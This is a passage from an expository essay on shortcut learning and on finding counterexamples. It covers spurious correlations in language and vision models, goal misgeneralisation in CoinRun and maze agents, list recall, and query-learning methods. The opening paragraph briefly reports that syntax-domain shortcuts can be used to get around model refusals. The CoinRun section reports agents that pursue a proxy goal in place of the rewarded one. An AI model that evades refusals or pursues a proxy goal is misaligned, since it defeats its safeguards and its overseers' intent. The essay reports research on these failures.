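The evidence linking failures to training data is strongest for Tülu 3, because its developers published the data and Murray and colleagues could trace failures to particular patterns in it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on accidental links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, and that these links can be used to get around refusals. But it describes its results for the commercial models GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models trained on the data set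 containing the links. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

Experimenters can avoid this uncertainty by planting the shortcut themselves. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) did this by linking certain family names to particular personal attributes in the training data. If most people named Novak in such data were born in one city, for example, a model might give that city as the birthplace of a Novak it knows nothing about. The planted links led models to state false facts with high confidence, which made the errors hard for hallucination detectors to catch. Training the models to decline questions they couldn't answer also stopped working when the links were strong. A proof for a simplified kind of learner suggests that this is hard to avoid because such learners have to rely on these links to generalise well. A learner of this kind that only memorises its data is easy to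 check but generalises badly.

Models that process images have similar problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best often relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns absent from the fine-tuning data, a better result than BERT's with passives, but it lowered the models' overall performance.

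It is less clear whether large models still use shortcuts on MNLI itself. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that deleting every noun from MNLI lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 81.5% to about 61%, after correcting for the model's growing tendency to repeat one answer. Guessing gives 33%, so GPT-4o kept 56% of its accuracy above chance. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI kept 72%. On ANLI, a harder set of sentence pairs, GPT-4o kept only 26% and RoBERTa 24%.

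A model that answers correctly without the nouns isn't using the full meaning of the sentences. But that doesn't prove it uses a shortcut when the nouns are there. A careful reader could also answer some of the pairs with missing nouns from a remaining "not", and a model that saw MNLI during pretraining may have memorized the answers.

### Running past the coin

Shortcuts can also affect the goal a system learns to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent takes actions, and training makes the actions that lead to rewards more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so reaching the end and reaching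 the coin predicted the reward equally well.

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills but used them for something other than the goal the reward defined.

Several shortcuts fit this behaviour, such as "move right" and "go to the end wall". To tell these two apart, the experimenters made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through, which favours "move right". But the part of the system that estimates future rewards gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So two parts of the system had learned different shortcuts from the same levels.

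Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. In these levels, an agent that runs past the coin reaches the end without a reward, which is a counterexample to the claim that reaching the end is rewarded. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and doing so in more levels reduced misses further. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they had not ignored it entirely.

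*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a more encouraging result from the same game. It first confirms that agents trained with the coin at the far right run past a coin in the middle. But an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere, even though nothing in its training contradicted the rule "coins matter only in the last fifth".

A little variety doesn't always have this effect. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. As the researchers enlarged the area where the cheese could be, the agents got better at finding it elsewhere, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the area was quite large.

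In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level went on learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, but without any information about rewards. Its developers report that it then pursued the coin correctly. Like the unlabelled red circle, these levels show that the two features can occur separately, but not which one is rewarded, so the algorithm needed some other basis for choosing the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training levels, and finds that it helps to train the agent on those where it falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned.

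### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the example of red squares and blue circles. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so which feature agents follow may depend on such details. No one could have predicted either result from the ambiguous data alone.

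The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. In 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, learning to pursue one object and then another, and features of the first object still attracted them after the second stage. When both objects were red, for instance, the agents valued red more and the second object's shape much less than when the colours differed.

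All these agents learned in small games, without the broad pretraining that helped RoBERTa. Brown and Young chose a toy setting to control the whole training history, so their results can't show how often goal misgeneralisation occurs in large language models.

### Several correct answers to one question

Shortcut features concern dependencies between columns, but language models also store relations in the original sense, such as which cities are in which country. If a model had wrongly learned that such a relation is functional, it should accept only one answer for each input and reject the other correct ones.

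The evidence suggests that neural networks do not make this mistake with common facts. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined the internal workings of several language models as they listed, for example, the cities of a country. The models first made all the correct answers more likely, then suppressed those they had already given. They therefore had several outputs for one input available at the same time.

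But a model can store several outputs and still fail to produce them all. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on 37 lists, including the planets, the popes and the 16 German states. Gemma-3 12B can usually name all 16 states in alphabetical order. But when the researchers started its answer with nine randomly chosen states, it tended to leave out Bremen. Models gave the most complete and accurate lists when the prompt included the first item in the usual order, and they did worst after a shuffled beginning.

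The earlier layers of Gemma-3 12B represented all the items about equally, while later layers increasingly arranged them in their usual order. Schrader and colleagues conclude that what a model can recall depends partly on the order in which it must give the answers. So if a model omits Bremen, this doesn't show that it lacks the fact that Bremen is a German state, much less that it represents Germany as having only 15 states.

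The popes and the planets are well-known lists that rarely change, and their members often appear together in the same text. Bruno's two jobs are less likely to appear together. If a hundred pages mention the bank and one mentions the evening college, a model may never learn the second job, or may rarely produce it. Models' success on these lists is therefore weak evidence of how they handle cases like Bruno's.

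Omissions matter when someone uses a model to build a knowledge base. Schrader and colleagues mention one such project, GPTKB, which extracted 105 million facts from GPT-4o mini. If a model gives only one employer for each person with two, the knowledge base will make the relation look functional, as the one-box forms did. *REAP* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from language models and allows for no answer, one answer or several. The paper warns that asking a model to recall all the answers in one step can leave out correct ones and add false ones.

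Some methods for estimating a language model's confidence work best when a question has only one correct answer. A common one is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. If a model names Bruno's bank five times and his college five times, all ten answers are right, but they agree poorly. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that as the number of correct answers to a question rose, Llama-3.1-70B was right more often, but nearly all the methods tested gave it lower confidence. The model's answers vary because the relation has several outputs, but the methods count that variation as doubt.

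Test sets can hide the problem. *MAPLE* (2026), a test of the facts that language models know, used another language model to remove every question with more than one correct answer, such as which positions a person has held. *MAPLE* also removed questions whose answer has changed over time. This makes the answers easier to mark, but a model that could only give one employer per person would lose no points for it.

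## How can a learner find the counterexamples it is not given?

The agents in CoinRun missed the coin much less often once their developers moved it in a few training levels. The developers could do this because they knew which counterexample was missing. A learner whose table lists only Bruno's job at the bank has to learn about Bruno's second job from another source. A teacher may supply it, someone may mention it when answering a question, or a program may find it by searching for cases where the learner's claim fails.

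### Near misses

In the 1970s, Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. *A Blocks World Learning Example* divides his method into three steps. The program starts with one known instance as its definition, generalises the definition to include other instances, and then restricts it to exclude near misses. A near miss is an object that is not an instance but differs only slightly from one.

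The first arch might be two upright bricks, slightly apart, with a third on top. If the next arch has a wedge on top, the program learns that the top block needn't be a brick. The teacher then pushes the uprights together until they touch and tells the program that this is not an arch. Only one thing has changed, so the program can infer that the uprights of an arch must not touch. If the teacher had also taken away the top block, the program couldn't tell which change mattered. In *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, a summary of Winston's work, Murdock (1997) concludes that a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples is enough for effective learning.

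A near miss is a negative example, so it corrects a definition that is too broad. The claim that everyone has one employer is too narrow, so correcting it takes Winston's generalising step, in which the teacher shows a true example that the claim excludes. The best such example differs as little as possible from what the learner has seen, such as a row with the same person and a different employer. But the teacher has to know that people can have two jobs and notice that the learner believes otherwise.

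### A table that contains the counterexamples

Database designers can get counterexamples from a program that generates an Armstrong relation, a table that satisfies a given list of dependencies and whatever follows from them but violates every other dependency. *Design by example* (1986) analyses how designers can use these tables alongside the usual lists of dependencies.

Suppose a designer of a table with the columns Person, Employer and City is sure that each employer is in one city, and the designer lists no other dependency. Three columns allow 3 × 2² = 12 possible dependencies. The designer's list implies two of them, Employer→City and {Person, Employer}→City. The invented rows in the table below violate the other ten.

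| Row | Person | Employer | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bruno | Harbour Bank | Alpha |
| 2 | Amara | Harbour Bank | Alpha |
| 3 | Bruno | Evening College | Alpha |
| 4 | Bruno | Oak School | Beta |

Rows 1 and 3 violate Person→Employer, rows 1 and 2 violate Employer→Person, and rows 1 and 4 violate Person→City. The same three pairs also violate the remaining seven dependencies. A designer who had never thought about second jobs now has to decide whether Bruno's rows could be real. If they could, Person→Employer is false; otherwise, the designer can add that dependency to the list.

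This works only if the designer leaves doubtful dependencies off the list. If the list also includes Person→Employer, the Armstrong relation could have Amara and Chen at City Hospital in Alpha, Dalia at Oak School in Alpha, and Bruno at Harbour Bank in Beta. Each person appears once, as in the original employer table, so the designer would see nothing to remind them that a person can have a second job.

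*Design by example* emphasizes that the size of these tables can be a problem. Imagine a table with 20 pairs of columns and one more column, X, which is determined by the two columns of any pair together. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose one column from each pair, and none of these choices determines X. Each choice needs a counterexample, which is two rows that agree on the chosen columns but differ on X. The same two rows can't serve for two different choices, because they would then agree on both columns of some pair and therefore on X. The table needs at least 1,449 rows to supply a different two for each choice, which is more than a designer is likely to read carefully.

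### A program that builds its own examples

A learner can also construct an example and ask someone to judge it. In *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, Sammut traces this idea to experiments on human concept learning that Bruner, Goodnow and Austin published in 1956. One strategy they identified was to take a positive example, change one attribute, and find out whether the result was still positive. If it was, that attribute was not part of the concept.

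Brian Cohen's program CONFUCIUS generalised a description by removing statements from it. It could then show its trainer the new description and ask whether it was right, but the trainer had to know the concept's logical definition to answer. Sammut's program, Marvin, instead built an object that fitted the new description and asked the trainer whether the object was an instance of the concept. In *Concept Learning by Experiment*, Sammut (1981) explains that Marvin could do this because it treated a description as a program that produces an object when run.

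For example, a trainer might want to teach Marvin which resorts Joe likes and begin with one on a sandy beach. Marvin's memory already contains the concept "coastal", which covers sandy beaches and rocky shores.

1. Marvin uses the description of the first resort as its hypothesis.
2. It generalises the hypothesis by replacing "on a sandy beach" with "coastal".
3. It builds a coastal resort, such as one on a rocky shore, and asks the trainer whether Joe would like it.
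4. If the trainer says yes, Marvin tries to generalise further. If the trainer says no, Marvin makes the hypothesis more specific and tests it again.

The resort in the third step tests the generalisation only if the earlier hypothesis excluded it. Another sandy resort would get a "yes" whether or not Joe likes rocky shores, just as 8, 10, 12 got a "yes" from Wason.

Sammut writes that Marvin also could not work unless every concept it needs were already in memory. He showed that, under this assumption, a single example is enough to distinguish a correct generalisation from one that goes too far. If Joe likes only resorts near an airport and Marvin has no concept of distance, it might happen to build a rocky resort near an airport. The trainer would approve, and Marvin would wrongly conclude that Joe likes all coastal resorts.

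Choosing good examples becomes harder when concepts overlap. *On Asking the Right Questions* (1988) criticises earlier programs for assuming that concepts form a hierarchy. It shows that their way of choosing test examples fails in more general arrangements, and it describes a new method that works for them.

### Tracing a false conclusion to one rule

Ehud Shapiro developed his Model Inference System at about the same time as Marvin. *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) describes the system, which is based on the philosopher Karl Popper's method of conjectures and refutations. The system starts with no rules and reads one fact at a time. If its rules don't imply a true fact, it adds a rule, preferably a narrower version of one it has already rejected. If its rules imply something false, it uses a procedure called contradiction backtracing to look for the rule responsible.

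For example, the system might have these two rules:

- Anyone who has entered an employer's building has a badge for it.
- Anyone who has a badge for an employer's building works for that employer.

Dalia once entered Harbour Bank as a customer, so the rules wrongly imply that she works there. The system asks whether Dalia has a badge for the bank. If she doesn't, the first rule is false, because its condition is true and its conclusion is false. If she does, the second rule is false for the same reason. In a longer chain, the system works backwards from the false conclusion and asks about one intermediate statement at a time until a single rule remains.

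The same procedure works for the law that each person has only one employer. Given both of Bruno's jobs, the law implies that Harbour Bank and Evening College are the same employer. A user who knows that they are different will confirm that Bruno has both jobs, so the law must be false. But the procedure starts from a false conclusion, so it can't begin until someone has supplied the second job.

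Shapiro's system asks another type of question when rules fail to produce a true fact. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives Shapiro's example of a faulty sorting program. The system asks whether the list [2, 1] has any sorted version, and when the user says yes, it asks for that version. Shapiro's user had to be prepared to list every output, whereas FILP's questions expected only one.

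Shapiro proved that his system eventually learns the target if its method of generating rules is general enough. Sammut notes that the search through possible rules can then become extremely large, and that Shapiro left open how to make it efficient.

### What different questions make learnable

Angluin developed a general theory of such questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether an item belongs to the target set. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed set equals the target. If it doesn't, the learner receives a counterexample, an item that the proposed set wrongly includes or leaves out. In a superset query, the learner asks only whether the proposed set contains the whole target, so any counterexample is a member of the target that the proposed set leaves out.

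The number of queries a learner needs can depend heavily on which of these types it can use. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 badges opens a safe. With membership queries, the learner may have to ask about 999 badges. Equivalence queries are no better if each guess has to name a single badge. If the learner wrongly guesses badge 7, the counterexample may be badge 7 itself, which eliminates only that badge. But if the learner uses a superset query to ask whether badge 7 is the only one that opens the safe, the counterexample has to be the right badge.

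The next example uses membership and equivalence queries together. A hospital lets a person into a ward if they have a badge, or if they have both a pass and an escort. The learner knows that entry may depend on a badge, a pass, an escort or a uniform, and that anyone who can enter could still enter if they had more of these.

1. The learner guesses that nobody may enter. The counterexample is a person with a badge, a pass and a uniform.
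2. The learner asks about the same person with one item missing at a time. Without the badge the answer is "no", but without the pass it is "yes", and without the uniform as well it is still "yes". A badge is therefore enough.
3. The learner guesses that people with a badge may enter. The counterexample is a person with a pass, an escort and a uniform.
4. Three more membership queries show that the pass and the escort are necessary and the uniform is not.
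5. The learner adds this condition to its guess, which is now correct.

This took three equivalence queries and six membership queries. For a rule with m alternative conditions and n possible items, Angluin's method needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and m × n membership queries. If equivalence queries return only "yes" or "no", without counterexamples, the number of queries needed grows exponentially for some rules of this type.

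| What the learner has to identify | Queries that are enough | Queries that may take exponentially many steps |
|---|---|---|
| One string of n binary digits | Superset | Equivalence, membership, subset and disjointness |
| Entry rules like the one above | Equivalence and membership | The same, but without counterexamples |
| Regular languages | Equivalence and membership | The same, but without counterexamples |
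| Strings that fit a pattern, such as a repeated part | Superset | Equivalence, membership and subset |

A subset query asks whether the target contains the whole proposed set, and a disjointness query asks whether the two sets have no members in common. Queries can help a lot with the regular languages, which Gold proved no learner can identify from positive examples alone. They help less with a family of N sets that Angluin describes, for which a learner may need N − 1 queries even with all six types she studied.

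A teacher can sometimes show a learner in one step what the learner would need hundreds of queries to find. For example, someone who knows which badge opens the safe can show the learner that badge. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys several measures of how many queries a class of targets requires. One of them, the teaching dimension, is based on how many labelled examples a teacher needs to single out the target.

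In practice, few people could answer an equivalence query about a complicated set. Angluin suggests that the learner instead draw random labelled examples and accept its guess if it agrees with all of them. To have at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a guess that is wrong on more than 10% of examples, the learner needs 37 draws for its first guess and 44 for its second. The number rises with each guess because every test is another chance to accept a bad guess by luck.

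Membership queries also have a practical problem. An expert can judge whether an X-ray shows a tumour, but Angluin points out that it may be hard for a program to generate a realistic X-ray with exactly the features it needs to test.

### Is there another output for this input?

The most useful question for testing whether a relation is functional is whether a given input has another output. In Angluin's terms, this is a disjointness query. For Bruno, the learner proposes the set of all pairs of Bruno with an employer other than Harbour Bank and asks whether any of them are true.

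In the town of 1,000 people, 100 have a second job. If the town has 500 employers, there are 500,000 possible pairs of a person and an employer. The learner's table lists one job per person, so 499,000 pairs are unlisted, and 100 of those are true.

| Question | Number needed for a 95% chance of a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Where does this person work? (one answer accepted) | No number is enough |
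| Does this person work for this unlisted employer? (random pairs) | About 15,000 |
| Does this person have any other employer? (random people) | 29 |
| Does the table list every job? (a missing job named if not) | 1 |

Better questions require the person answering to know more. Anyone at the college can confirm that Bruno works there. To say that he has no other employer, someone has to know that none of the other 499 employs him. Bruno can answer from memory, but a clerk might have to search every employer's records. Only someone who already has the complete list could reliably answer the last question in the table.

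A "yes" is much easier to check than a "no", because the learner can ask for the second employer's name and contact it. This also helps the learner avoid counting two names for the same employer as a counterexample. The learner has no comparable way to check a "no", and would need a correct "no" from all 1,000 people to prove that the relation is functional.

The learner can ask fewer questions by choosing people who are more likely to have a second job. If 30% of part-time workers have one, asking nine random part-time workers is enough for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. But if all nine say no, the learner has evidence only about part-time workers.

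### Propose, check, add the failure, repeat

When the target is a computer program, another program can often do the checking. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a language in which programmers leave holes in their code for a synthesiser to fill. The synthesiser uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One part proposes code for the holes that works on a small set of inputs. Another searches for an input on which the proposal fails and adds it to the set, and then the cycle repeats.

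His simplest example multiplies a number x by an unknown constant and requires the result to equal x + x. Suppose the constant can be any whole number from 0 to 9 and the synthesiser randomly picks 0 as the first input.

| Round | Inputs so far | Proposal | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x × 5 | Fails for x = 1, which gives 5 instead of 2 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | x × 2 | No failure |

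Every constant fits the input 0, so that input confirms the first proposal without testing it. The counterexample x = 1 rules out every constant except 2. The synthesiser found the answer from only these two inputs, although the checker covered many more.

Solar-Lezama's method assumes that a few inputs usually cover all the difficult cases. For code that removes an item from a list, these might be a middle item, the first item, the last item and the only item. In one test on an encryption program, the synthesiser found more than 1,024 constants after trying only 600 proposals. The assumption fails for a program that adds two four-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table, because each input reveals only one entry and the synthesiser has to go through all 256.

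Learning who works for whom is like filling in that table, because a learner can't infer Dalia's jobs from Bruno's answer. Showing that the relation is not functional is easier, because one counterexample is enough.

Jha and Seshia (2014) state in *Are There Good Mistakes* that the method is guaranteed to find a correct program if there are finitely many possible programs. This assumes that one of them is correct; if none is, the synthesiser eventually runs out of proposals and reports that there is no solution. With infinitely many possible programs, the method may never stop. One of Solar-Lezama's examples requires a constant whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No whole number has infinitely many such digits, so the checker can always find a later digit that is wrong.

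The guarantee also covers only the inputs that the checker examines. Solar-Lezama's synthesiser can write list-reversal code in less than a minute, but that test covered only lists below a maximum length of four. FOIL's faulty rule for reversing lists would have passed the same check, since it worked for every list of up to four items in its vocabulary. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, an earlier paper by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, dealt with finite programs, for which the compiler can guarantee that the result meets the specification.

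The checker needs that specification to recognise a failure. Programmers often supply it as a simpler, slower program that gives the right answers. Facts about the world usually have no equivalent. If the learner had a complete and correct list of who works for whom, it could look for repeated names and wouldn't need any other way to find counterexamples.

### Finding counterexamples for trained networks

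Researchers who want to expose shortcuts in neural networks also lack a complete specification, so they usually have people label new examples. In one method, which resembles Winston's near misses, people build a contrast set by changing test examples slightly so that the correct labels change too. A red square labelled 1 might become a red circle labelled 0. A network that relies on colour will label both 1 and get the circle wrong.

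Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) and applied them to ten language data sets. Models did significantly worse on the changed examples than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Each changed example is very similar to its original, so unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain the drop. But people have to think of the changes, so a contrast set can miss a shortcut that nobody suspects.

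In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that make a model fail, with the model responding as they write. Developers then train a model on those examples. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either to make a model fail or in the ordinary way. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial data sets but worse on varied tests from other sources. Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the method caused the difference. One plausible reason is that questions written to make a model fail are unlike the questions people normally ask.

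A third method is to look for examples on which equally good models disagree. For example, a network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape disagree about a red circle, and a single label shows which is right. If red circles make up 0.2% of a large collection of unlabelled pictures, 100 random pictures have an 18% chance of including one, but a program that compares the two networks' answers can pick one out immediately.

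Angluin describes a version of this idea for finite lists of hypotheses. The learner guesses according to the majority of the hypotheses that still fit. Each wrong guess rules out at least half of those hypotheses, so a list of 1,000 requires at most ten guesses.

Choosing examples by disagreement doesn't always help real networks. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) compared several methods, some based on disagreement, for choosing which examples to label for models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four data sets, the methods did no better than random choice. They tended to pick groups of examples that the models couldn't learn, such as questions that require reading text in the image or outside knowledge. Disagreement can therefore mean that an example is too hard for the models, rather than that its label would be informative.

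More recent results on related methods are also mixed. The 2025 SpuriVerse study fine-tuned models, and the 2026 study by Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to choose better tests. In both studies, the benefits partly carried over to new problems, but these were of the same general type as the training problems. This is evidence that counterexamples can help with more than the exact failures they came from, but weaker evidence that they help on unfamiliar data in general.

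### When the answers are wrong or the search finds nothing

All these methods depend on someone or something that recognises a counterexample. Angluin warns that in any practical setting the answers are likely to contain errors, either random or caused by consistent ignorance or bias. Repeating a question helps with random errors. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if Bruno is hiding his evening job, he will give the same wrong answer every time, so the learner would do better to ask the college.

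Errors are especially harmful when each question depends on the previous answer. If Shapiro's system needs ten answers to find a false rule and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong, and the system may then reject a true rule. But later work by Angluin and co-authors shows that some targets, including finite automata and decision trees, can still be learned in a reasonable number of steps even from maliciously wrong answers.

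A checker may also miss the same counterexamples as the learner. If a programmer wants to square a number but mistakenly specifies x + x, the checker will accept x × 2, because it compares the program with the specification, not with what the programmer wanted. Likewise, two networks that both rely on colour will give the same answer for every red circle, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

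A search that finds no counterexample is evidence that the relation is functional, just as a clean sample is. If the search has probability w of finding a counterexample in a non-functional relation (its power), then finding none multiplies the odds that the relation is functional by 1/(1 − w). In the town with 500 employers, asking about 500 random unlisted pairs has a power of about 10%, so 500 "no" answers multiply the odds by only 1.1. If the learner instead asks 500 random people whether they have another employer, it will almost certainly find someone who does, provided they answer truthfully.

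A second checker adds evidence only if it can find counterexamples that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each have a 90% chance of finding a counterexample if one exists. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss is 1%, and two unsuccessful searches multiply the odds that the relation is functional by 100. If they always miss the same cases, the second search adds nothing and the factor remains 10. A language model that checks another model's claim about Bruno could easily miss the same counterexamples if both learned from web pages that mention only the bank.
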